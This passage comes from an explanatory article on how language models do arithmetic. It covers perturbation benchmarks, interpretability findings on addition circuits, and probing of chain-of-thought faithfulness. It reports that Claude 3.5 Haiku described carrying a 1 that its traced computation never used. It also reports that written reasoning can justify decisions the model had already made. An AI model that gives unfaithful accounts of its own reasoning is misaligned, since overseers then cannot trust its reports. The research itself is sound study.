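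Larger numbers could explain part of any real decline. One original question is about 62 toys, but its template allows 100 to 500. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimates that this change alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting three additions right from 86.6% to 82.1%. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma2-9B-it's solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. For a solution with three equations, that difference would lower accuracy by less than 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 8. In the repeat by Długosz and colleagues, however, the same model's accuracy fell by only 3.4 points.

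Długosz and colleagues tested 20 open models using a statistical method that accounts for the 50 versions of each question being related. Eight models showed a significant change when considered separately, but only the small model Phi-2 still did after a correction for testing 20 models. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%. The team also confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, the changes in four of the eight models were no longer significant.

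Still, accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, which suggests that the changes had some effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues also report that Gemma2-9B sometimes failed problems it had solved before when they changed only the names, which larger numbers can't explain. A pure procedure wouldn't be sensitive to names. But the inconsistency doesn't show that the model had memorized the originals, since an unfamiliar name could also cause errors in a model that usually finds the right equation.

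### Irrelevant clauses

The drops in the last column of the table are far too large for these statistical objections to explain, and the ICLR Blogposts analysis found them significant for all 25 models. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B set up the wrong equation by subtracting the five small kiwis, then correctly calculated its result as 185.

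The models may have used the irrelevant clauses because details in a question, such as the small size of some kiwis, are usually there for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this idea. The original questions with irrelevant clauses weren't public, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones and GPT-5.5 to judge which clauses were truly irrelevant. Only 117 questions passed. On those, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 was 0 to 2 points lower than without a clause, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Without the filter, the drop was similar to the one in 2024.

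GPT-4o was also in the original study, so its recovery must come from the choice of clauses and not from two years of progress. The filter may also have made the test too easy, because a model that decides which clauses are irrelevant will tend to discard the ones that other models find confusing. A stricter test would have people judge the clauses.

Some of the original failures are hard to explain as cooperation. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies, and the question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The listed prices are this year's and add up to $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year.

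People also make this kind of mistake. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), which reports an earlier test with irrelevant sentences, cites research on how such information disrupts arithmetic in inattentive children. If a child who subtracts the small kiwis can still calculate, a model that makes the same mistake may be able to as well. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't give their questions to people, so we don't know how much people's scores would drop.

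At least one model still has this weakness. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt the test for Llama-3.3-70B, using clauses that a person selected as irrelevant but plausible. For comparison, they put the same numbers into neutral descriptions. They traced the failures to the stage where the model chooses its operations, before it does any arithmetic, which fits the kiwi example.

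*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 GSM8K problems in seven ways, each at several strengths. Only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the problems included distracting material, and the stronger models handled most changes in wording and format. So new names and numbers are no longer a serious obstacle for strong models on problems of this difficulty, and clearly irrelevant clauses seem to do little harm. These models still have trouble multiplying long numbers exactly without written working.

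### What current models can do in mathematics

Grade-school problems are now a poor test of the limits of the best models. QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score when that tier appeared in July 2025 was about 5%.

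AI systems have also proved previously unproved theorems. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The proofs come with versions that a computer can check line by line.

A model can't recall a proof that didn't exist when it was trained, so simple recall cannot explain everything these systems do. Any account based on templates also has to explain how models combine familiar pieces into a long, correct and original argument. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a 2026 survey, still attributes arithmetic errors to superficial pattern-matching, citing research from 2024.

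The proofs don't show how the model produced them. A proof checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones, but the model might have found that line with a general procedure, with a remembered technique, or after many failed attempts guided by heuristics. A system can also write a correct proof over thousands of forward passes and still be unable to multiply two five-digit numbers in a single pass. Researchers have to study the model's internals to find out what happens within a pass.

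### The missing experiment

No published trial seems to have compared Chunked Symbolism or an equation-first prompt with prose reasoning on altered problems. Gao and colleagues' test with seven-digit numbers compared only direct answering, prose and code. *Reason from Future* (2025) used GSM-Symbolic to compare prose with a method that reasons backwards from the goal, and accuracy fell with both.

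Długosz and colleagues came closest, trying four more prompts on the eight models with significant changes. One put each equation on its own line after a short phrase in words. Another added a list of the given quantities and a statement of what to find. The other two asked for Python functions, one with that list and statement and one without. The averages below are calculated from their results for the eight models.

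| Prompt | Original questions, % | New names and numbers, % | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 54.9 | 45.6 | −9.2 |
| Equations on separate lines | 43.8 | 39.7 | −4.0 |
| The same, with headings | 47.8 | 44.5 | −3.2 |
| Code | 54.6 | 55.1 | +0.4 |
| Code, with headings | 56.3 | 54.9 | −1.3 |

With both equation prompts, accuracy on the altered questions was slightly lower than with prose. The gap between the original and altered questions narrowed only because accuracy on the original questions fell more, so the smaller gap doesn't show that separate equations make a model more robust. With code, accuracy on the altered questions rose by more than 9 points, at least partly because Python did the arithmetic.

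The choice of models also exaggerates the improvement. Długosz and colleagues picked these eight because they had large drops with the prose prompt, and some of those drops were probably due to chance and wouldn't recur with any other prompt. The equation prompts also weren't really formula-style, since they described quantities in words ("Number of chocolates Leah originally had: 32") rather than symbols.

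*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a more symbolic format, with lines such as "ben=ryan-10", and changes the meaning of the arithmetic signs. For example, if + means "add and then subtract 2", 20 + 10 is 28, so a model that recalls the stored sum of 30 gets the wrong answer. However, the models were trained with the new definitions, so the results don't show what a prompt alone would do.

The missing trial would test the same model on the same problems with formula-style, prose, direct-answer and code prompts. Each problem would appear in five versions: the original, one with new numbers of the same length, one with longer numbers, one with new wording and one with an added irrelevant clause. The experimenter would score the equation and its result separately. If formula-style prompting mainly helps the model carry out the calculation, its advantage over direct answering should grow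 as the numbers get longer, but reworded problems should lead to about as many wrong equations as they do with prose prompts.

Formula-style prompting could do worse than prose on problems with irrelevant clauses. Chunked Symbolism tells the model to pick out the numbers in the question and define a variable for each. In the kiwi problem, the model would define a variable for the five small kiwis, which may make it more likely to subtract them.

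## Measurements inside models during a single arithmetic step

In formula-style working, a model repeatedly has to fill in a result, as it does after "36 + 59 =". If the model's tokens can hold a whole two-digit number, a single forward pass produces the 95. Since 2024, several research groups have looked inside models during that pass. Most found that the model uses broadly the same method, estimating the size of the answer and separately working out its last digit or some other exact remainder. The groups disagree about whether this amounts to an algorithm.

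Besides attention heads, which copy information between tokens, each layer has a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP, which revises each token's hidden state separately. The MLP contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron becomes more or less active depending on the hidden state, then adds its own fixed pattern to that state.

A researcher may find a value in a model's hidden state even if the model never uses that value, so interventions provide stronger evidence. In activation patching, the researcher runs a model on two problems, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Ablations inside a model set part of its internal state to zero or to its average value.

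### Numbers as positions on several dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three open models add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that the hidden state h for a number a is approximately

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a table of coefficients that they fit to each model. The list in brackets has nine entries. The first, a itself, grows steadily like the marks on a ruler. Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a hand on a dial that goes round once every T numbers. A line combined with a dial traces out a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalized helix.

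To add two numbers on a dial, you add their angles. On the dial with period 10, each number is 36° further round than the one before, so 36 is at mark 6 (216°) and 59 is at mark 9 (324°). These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. Mark 5 is at 180°, so the answer ends in 5. The other dials work the same way.

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | What it shows about the answer |
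|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The model stores cosines and sines instead of angles, so to add two angles it would need a rule such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. For 36 and 59 on the period-10 dial, this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1. The matching formula for the sine gives 0, and together they put the hand at 180°. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a very small transformer trained only to add numbers and keep the remainder used this method. Researchers now call it the Clock algorithm.

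The other dials are useful because the marks on the period-100 dial are only 3.6° apart, so a slight error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbouring marks are 36° apart on the period-10 dial and 180° apart on the period-2 dial. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about the small transformer. On a single dial, the right answer, 13, gets the highest score, but 12 and 14 also score well. Combining dials that turn at different speeds separates 13 from 12 and 14.

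A straight-line representation of numbers would work badly on its own for the same reason. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to the way GPT-J, one of the three models, represents numbers. The fit was excellent, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be perfect). But when they used positions along this line to add numbers, they got fewer than 20% of the sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%.

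### How much the helix explains

GPT-J correctly answered 80.5% of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J most closely and described three stages in its processing after it reads the numbers.

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
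3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses a helix to represent numbers when it adds. The test gives the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaces the hidden state for that number with the one the helix formula gives for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score 86% as much as inserting the model's full hidden state for the right number. The figure was 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms and 74% for a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size. The replacement had no useful effect when the formula was fitted to numbers in shuffled order, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything.

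They also found that GPT-J could solve 80% of the test problems using 1% of its neurons, with the rest held at their average values. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with values from a helix-style formula preserved about 75% of the performance.

The main gap is in the second stage. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the MLPs produce a helix for the sum, but they couldn't find the multiplications of sines and cosines that the Clock algorithm needs. The sum's helix also explains less in Llama3.1-8B, by far the most accurate of the three models, and they suspect that the model also uses other methods. The account is also weaker for other operations. When GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, the helix recovered 66% of the effect of the full hidden state, compared with 85% for the general-purpose summary.

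GPT-J's errors are consistent with it representing numbers on several dials. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Two numbers 10 apart have the same positions on the dials with periods 2, 5 and 10, and differ only on the period-100 dial and the ruler. This overlap is a more likely cause than forgotten carries. A forgotten carry would make an answer 10 too low, but such errors weren't significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more.

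### Size and remainder

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already separated the rough part of the calculation from the exact part in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of a separate test set right, then read off a provisional answer at each of its 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, these answers were seldom correct but often within 10 of the right answer.

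Researchers used Fourier analysis to split the model's scores for all possible answers, arranged along the number line, into waves. A slow wave, which may take hundreds of numbers to rise and fall, raises the scores of answers of about the right size. A fast wave raises the scores of answers with the right remainder. For 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 peaks at every even number. The strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the sum of the five largest waves, fast or slow, peaked at the right answer, 108.

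Zhou and colleagues then filtered out the slow or the fast waves. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

| Waves removed | From attention, % | From MLPs, % | From both, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (size) | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Fast (remainder) | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

Removing the slow waves from the MLPs made the model's answers wrong by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but their last digits were still right. Removing the fast waves from attention made its answers wrong by less than 6. Each half of the calculation can therefore fail while the other still works, which would be hard to explain if the model retrieved whole stored answers.

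The roles of attention and MLPs seem to vary between models. In GPT-2-XL, attention supplied most of the remainder, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs did nearly all the adding in GPT-J.

Zhou and colleagues traced the fast waves to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from ordinary text. The same network trained on sums alone scored 94.4%, showed no fast waves and was often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached only 54.0% when trained on sums from scratch. Its accuracy rose to 100% when the researchers gave it the pretrained model's starting hidden states for number tokens and kept them fixed. Pretraining had evidently produced a representation of numbers that suits addition.

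Pretraining may not be necessary, however. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a model trained on addition from scratch develops the waves with some tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) but not others. All the language models in that study had waves in their number representations, but whether a simple classifier could separate the numbers by remainder depended on the training data, network design, tokenizer and training method. Waves in a model's hidden states therefore don't guarantee that it can use them to add.

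Zhou and colleagues suggest that commercial models use the same mechanism, because every mistake by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on their test, and 87% of those by PaLM 2, was off by a multiple of 10. This evidence is weak because a system that used column addition and sometimes dropped a carry would make the same kind of mistake, and nobody could look inside these models to check.

### A bag of heuristics

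Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in Llama3-8B and three other models and found many narrow rules. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others respond when one of the numbers is even, or has a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. In subtraction, some neurons respond when the two numbers are equal and raise the score of 0. Some division neurons raise the scores of a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

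Nikankin and colleagues first located the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic. Three attention heads copy the first number, the operation sign and the second number to the last token, and the MLPs from layer 16 onwards raise the score of the right answer. When they kept these parts and a few more attention heads but replaced everything else with averages, the right answer kept 90% to 98% of its relative score, with multiplication lowest and subtraction highest.

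Those high percentages show where the calculation happens, but not that it consists of heuristics, since the parts kept included every MLP in full. In a more specific test, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep the score high. A program then compared the problems that activated each of these neurons most with the problems covered by various rules, and counted an overlap of at least 60% as a match. It matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule. This matching was fairly lenient, because a neuron could match any of a long list of rules, including ranges of several lengths and remainders for 11 different divisors.

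The knock-out experiments are better evidence that the model uses these rules. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The loss was only partial because each problem falls under several rules. Switching off a modest number of neurons drawn from all the rules that apply to a given problem caused far more errors than switching off the same number from other rules.

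In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more of the neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but on average they raised the score of the right answer slightly less. The mistakes therefore didn't come from a shortage of rules. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models add with many rules that each contribute a little, and use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization."

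### Tracing 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, computes 36 + 59. They describe the results and the method in companion papers on the company's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLPs using features, artificial units that are easier to interpret than neurons because only a few hundred are active at a time. They then mapped how the active features influenced one another and the answer.

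The map has two main paths.

- **Rough size:** Features for the approximate values of the two numbers activate one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate one for "_6 + _9", which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

Combining the paths gives 95, the only number ending in 5 that is within 5 of 92. The "_6 + _9" feature works like an entry in the table of one-digit sums that children memorize.

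The table has a mathematical explanation. Each feature in this analysis, like a neuron in a simple MLP, adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a feature is meant to detect sums of 5, so it must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions, paired differently, make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two totals are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore can't detect a sum in one step and needs intermediate features for particular combinations.

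The researchers tested the map by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, but the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough values disrupted the size path but not the last-digit path. But suppressing the feature for 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, and the researchers caution against reading too much into the exact numbers.

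The same "_6 + _9" feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku has to predict the year of publication. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed to 1998. In a table of astronomical observations, the feature helps predict the minute at which an observation ends. Haiku can evidently apply part of its addition method to problems that aren't written as sums.

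### What Haiku wrote about its method

After Haiku answered 95, the researchers asked how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. But when they traced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. None of them carried a 1, and the rough-size path had supplied the tens digit.

The explanation was partly right, since the model did combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit, but it gave the wrong source for the 9 in 95. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its method of adding because it produced correct predictions, so nothing in training would make the explanation match the method.

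This matters for how people read a model's working, but it isn't direct evidence about chain of thought, because Haiku's explanation came after the answer, like the late working in the ablation experiments. A carry that a model writes before its answer may contribute to that answer.

The tracing method also has limits. The substitute network reproduced the output of Haiku's MLPs with an error of about 22%, and the researchers labelled the groups of features by hand. They also held the attention patterns fixed, so the map doesn't explain how the model decides which numbers to add. In the *Polymer* example, making that decision means setting up the problem, which is the harder part to explain.

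### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary. A neuron that responds to even results is one of Nikankin's heuristics, but it also reads the period-2 wave. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 indicates the result's approximate size, as long-period waves do. The Anthropic researchers describe their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method, and also match them to Nikankin's heuristics.

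Haiku has features for sums that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, which waves don't describe well. Nikankin and colleagues likewise argue that waves are only part of a larger mechanism. The accounts still differ on how organized the rules are. In the Clock account, neurons work together to turn dials, while a "bag" suggests that each rule contributes to the answer independently.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found strong evidence that addition in Llama-3.1-8B depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

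The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron in a group pushes the hand of a dial in its own direction, and together they move it to the right position for the sum. The group therefore performs addition on a dial, though each neuron alone might look like a heuristic. In the period-2 group, one neuron responds to odd sums and another to even ones. When the researchers switched off just these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

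This study also suggests how a model might do the multiplication missing from the helix account. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two values computed from the hidden state, which the simple MLPs in GPT-J can't do directly. For questions about dates and times, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depended mainly on the first number and the other on the second. For plain sums, though, both values depended on both numbers, so the exact steps are still unclear.

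Feucht and colleagues mainly studied questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 with the ordinary method to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and a dial with 12 marks would be the natural method. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the hidden state from this question into an unrelated sum, the model usually answered 14, or sometimes 114, which has the same position as 14 on all the dials.

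Their experiment also shows that set-up, execution and the conversion of the sum to a month can succeed or fail separately within a single pass. When Llama named the wrong month, the copied state still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. For example, Llama might name the wrong month for twenty months after October while the copied state still produces 30. In that case the model has done the addition but failed to turn 30 into June, and a benchmark would record this as a failure to calculate.

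Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) give a different description in *Modular Arithmetic*. They found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in several models. When a model was adding 347 + 231 = 578, for example, they could change its answer to 573 by giving the units group the activity it has during 261 + 512 = 773. In Llama 3 8B, this kind of intervention changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the much larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

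Baeumel and colleagues propose that heuristics are fragments of these digit groups. In a small sample, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. But in Llama 3 8B, the groups included an average of about 60% of the neurons in each relevant MLP, compared with 1.5% in Nikankin's study and 0.2% in that of Feucht and colleagues. Groups that large probably include many neurons that respond to a digit but contribute little to the answer.

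The main experiments also used only sums without carries, in which every column is independent. In a follow-up, the researchers gave the units group activity from a sum in which the units column carries. The units digit changed, but the tens digit mostly didn't go up by 1. They conclude that the model handles carries elsewhere. This would make sense if, as in Haiku, the tens digit comes from a separate estimate of the sum's size, because the model would then never need to move a 1 from column to column.

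### Multiplication and longer numbers

Researchers understand multiplication much less well. Nikankin and colleagues needed 20 attention heads to account for it in Llama3-8B, compared with 6 for each of the other operations. A rough estimate and the last digit would not be enough to identify most products. For 347 × 86, the estimate would have to be within 5 of 29,842, an error of less than 0.02%, whereas an error of 5% is good enough for 36 + 59.

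Small transformers trained specifically on multiplication learn more systematic methods. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines one that multiplies two numbers and keeps the remainder. The network treats both numbers as powers of the same base, so it can multiply them by adding their exponents. Working with remainders after division by 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1. The network adds the exponents on a dial, as in the Clock method, but this gives only the remainder, not the whole product.

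Two other studies found carries in small models. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) breaks multiplication by a single digit into subtasks (multiplying each pair of digits, producing a carry and using the carry) and links particular attention heads to them. The model in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) multiplies four-digit numbers and writes a space before each digit of the answer. Its hidden states at those spaces represent the carry into the next digit. The paper contrasts this with large pretrained models, in which several studies found no systematic carrying, and suggests that these models never had to learn it during training because their data didn't require it.

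A space contains no digits, so this model calculates carries without writing them down, but the format had to give it a place to do so. Reversing the digits helped in a similar way in the addition experiments, where the change of layout made a method learnable.

The addition studies above all concentrate on answers that fit in one token, and nobody has shown how dials or heuristics would extend to a sum of two twelve-digit numbers. Even within the single-token range, GPT-J represents numbers of 100 or more differently from smaller ones. Gemma 2 9B has a token for each digit, so it has to write the leftmost digit of an answer first. Baeumel and colleagues found one large group of neurons for that digit and a smaller group for the next digit. The smaller group may check for a carry.

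The models are also old, and none is a reasoning model. Nobody seems to have published a comparable tracing of a current frontier model. Apart from one test of multiplying by 1.5, these studies used whole numbers, whereas a formula-style solution to a physics problem may contain many decimals, such as 2.5 and 3.75.

### Does this count as computing?

Recall of whole sums fits these results worst of the four ways to reach an answer set out earlier. Stored answers wouldn't explain why suppressing one feature changes the answer from 95 to 98, or why removing one kind of wave makes the size of an answer wrong but leaves its last digit correct. A large model could still store all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Recall does play a part, since Haiku appears to have memorized the sums of single digits, which people also rely on when they add in columns.

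Templates explain little here because they concern how a problem is set up, and "36 + 59 =" is already set up. They could matter in the *Polymer* example, where the model has to recognize that it should add a volume number and a founding date.

It is harder to say whether the model uses heuristics or a general procedure. One reason to think it uses a procedure is that a close estimate of the sum and its exact last digit are enough to determine the answer. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, only one candidate is close enough. This holds for every pair of numbers whose sum the model can estimate this closely, including pairs it has never seen. Someone who reasoned that 36 + 59 is a little over 90 and must end in 5 would be calculating, even without carrying. Llama also reuses the same neurons for sums, months, weekdays and hours,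 as we'd expect from a general procedure but not from rules tied to one kind of question.

However, this method doesn't work for arbitrarily long numbers. An estimate has to become proportionally more precise as the numbers grow, and the dials have a largest period, beyond which different answers give the same readings. The individual rules are also unreliable. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that did not activate on some problems their rules should have covered. Llama3-8B gave wrong answers when many small contributions to the right answer added up to too little, whereas column addition doesn't depend on such a total.

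These models probably do compute small sums, but by a method that works only over a limited range. The method is made up of heuristics, and at least in Llama-3.1-8B, some of them work together to carry out real addition on each dial. "Pattern-matching" describes the individual features well but not their combined effect, which can fairly be called an algorithm, though it differs from the one taught in school.

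For formula-style prompting, the size of each step therefore matters more than its notation. Even an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 can nearly always complete "36 + 59 =" correctly in a single pass, but "347 × 86 =" may be outside the range of these methods. That is another reason to write out the partial products, provided that later passes use them.

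## Probes and interventions while a model writes equations

Writing 347 × 6 = 2082 helps only if the model uses 2082 when it later adds the partial products. The model might instead compute the answer while reading the question and then write lines that lead up to it. Researchers call written working faithful if the answer depends on it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying a 1 wasn't faithful, but Haiku wrote it only after giving the answer. On small arithmetic problems, models seem to calculate from the values they have written, but on questions a model can answer without any working, the written steps often make little difference to the answer.

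### When a probe can read the values

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models short problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three solved examples in the prompt showed the format of the working, which for this problem is:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

If a model computes the answer while reading the question, its hidden states should contain the 6 before it starts this line. To check this, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a variable's value from a hidden state. They used a separate probe for every variable, token and layer, training each on 10,000 problems and testing it on 2,000 others that shared no sums with the first set. They counted a value as available once a probe's accuracy passed 90%.

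The problems had five levels of difficulty. The table shows the best accuracy that any probe reached in Qwen2.5-7B before the working began.

| Level | Example | Accuracy before the working, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | A 35.8, B 100 |
| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | A 49.2, B 21.6 |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | A 17.9, B 50.5 |
| 4 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | A 17.2, B 47.7, C 43.7 |
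| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | A 18.1, B 22.6, C 50.6 |

Probes could always read a value that the question stated outright, such as B at level 1. They reached 36 to 51% for values that took one operation to find, and only 17 to 23% for values that took two or three. During the working, accuracy rose to at least 94.7% for every value the model needed. (For A at level 3, one of the paper's tables gives 97.4% and another gives 100%.)

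The researchers tested nine models at level 3. Before the working, the best probe accuracy ranged from 17.8% to 26.0% for A and from 28.9% to 67.4% for B. For five models, the accuracy for A was exactly 17.8%, which is probably what a probe gets by always predicting the most common digit. So a linear probe could find no sign of the final answer in most of the models before they started writing, although some had often worked out B. During the working, accuracy was 100% for both values in eight models and above 93% in the other, Llama3.2-3B.

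At level 2, the equations come in the order needed to solve them, so a model could calculate as it reads. But before the model started writing its working, probes could read the final answer only 21.6% of the time. Level 4 adds a variable, C, that the answer doesn't need. Probes read B and C about equally well before the working started. As the model wrote its working, probe accuracy rose to 100% for B but fell to 23.7% for C, which the model never writes. These results fit a model that calculates each value when it is about to write it.

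### What a probe can miss

The probes' high accuracy during the working is weaker evidence about how the model computes than it looks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe for B first passed 90% on the last token before the model wrote B's value. A model that is about to write 5 must have the 5 in its hidden state, whatever method it used to compute it.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, demonstrate the problem using puzzles in which a model names several candidates before choosing one. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time, but the model's eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. When they tested Qwen3-8B on exam questions, however, the eventual answer was easier to identify than the next candidate.

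The low probe accuracy before the working is therefore the more informative result. It doesn't prove that the value is absent, because a linear probe can miss a value that the model stores in a nonlinear form. Qwen2.5-7B also got 77.8% of the two-step problems right when the examples in the prompt gave only the final answer, so it can often do both steps without writing down the first.

The format of the examples also affected how accurately probes could read the values of A and B in advance. When the examples showed full working, probe accuracy for A was 17.9%. It rose to 34.8% when they listed only the results ("B = 5, A = 6") and to 40.8% when they had no working at all. For B, it rose from 50.5% to about 69% with either short format. The model apparently does more of the calculation in advance when the format has it write less. Listing only the results barely reduced the model's own accuracy,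 and it still got 99.5% of the problems right.

### Replacing hidden states

Kudo and colleagues tested whether the model uses these values by applying activation patching to Qwen2.5-7B with pairs of problems. For example, with a pair whose answers were 6 and 7, they replaced the hidden states for one equation in the first problem with those from the second, four layers at a time, and counted how often the model wrote 7 instead of 6.

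Copying states from the question had little effect on the final answer, while copying states from the working often changed it. Each value depended mostly on the last equation that contained the relevant information. When the model was about to write the 5 in "B = 5", the states at "B = 2 + 3" in the working mattered, but those at the same equation in the question hardly did. When it was about to write the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", the states at "B = 5" mattered and those at "B = 2 + 3" did not. The model was probably copying the stored result, because redoing the sum would have required "B = 2 + 3" again.

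Results from the other models were broadly similar, although in those outside the Qwen family the question had a weak influence on B's value.

Because of this dependence, a wrong value spreads to later lines. Llama3.2-3B sometimes wrote a wrong value for B, such as 0 instead of 4, even though a probe had found the 4 in the hidden states at an earlier token. The later lines then used the wrong value.

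The experiment covers a narrow kind of arithmetic. Every value is a single digit, and a model can easily solve two-step problems of this size in a single forward pass. The problems are also given as equations, so the results provide no evidence about how models set up equations.

The researchers also kept the written text fixed while they swapped hidden states, and had the model generate only the next value. A state from the question therefore could not influence the answer by changing the working in between. They leave open whether the model's earlier state shaped what it wrote.

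In some tasks, a model settles on a choice before it writes out its reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models that had to decide whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could predict the decision, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the hidden states towards the opposite decision, behaviour changed in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. A model could likewise settle on multiplying or dividing before it writes an equation, but neither study tests this.

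### Changing a number in the working

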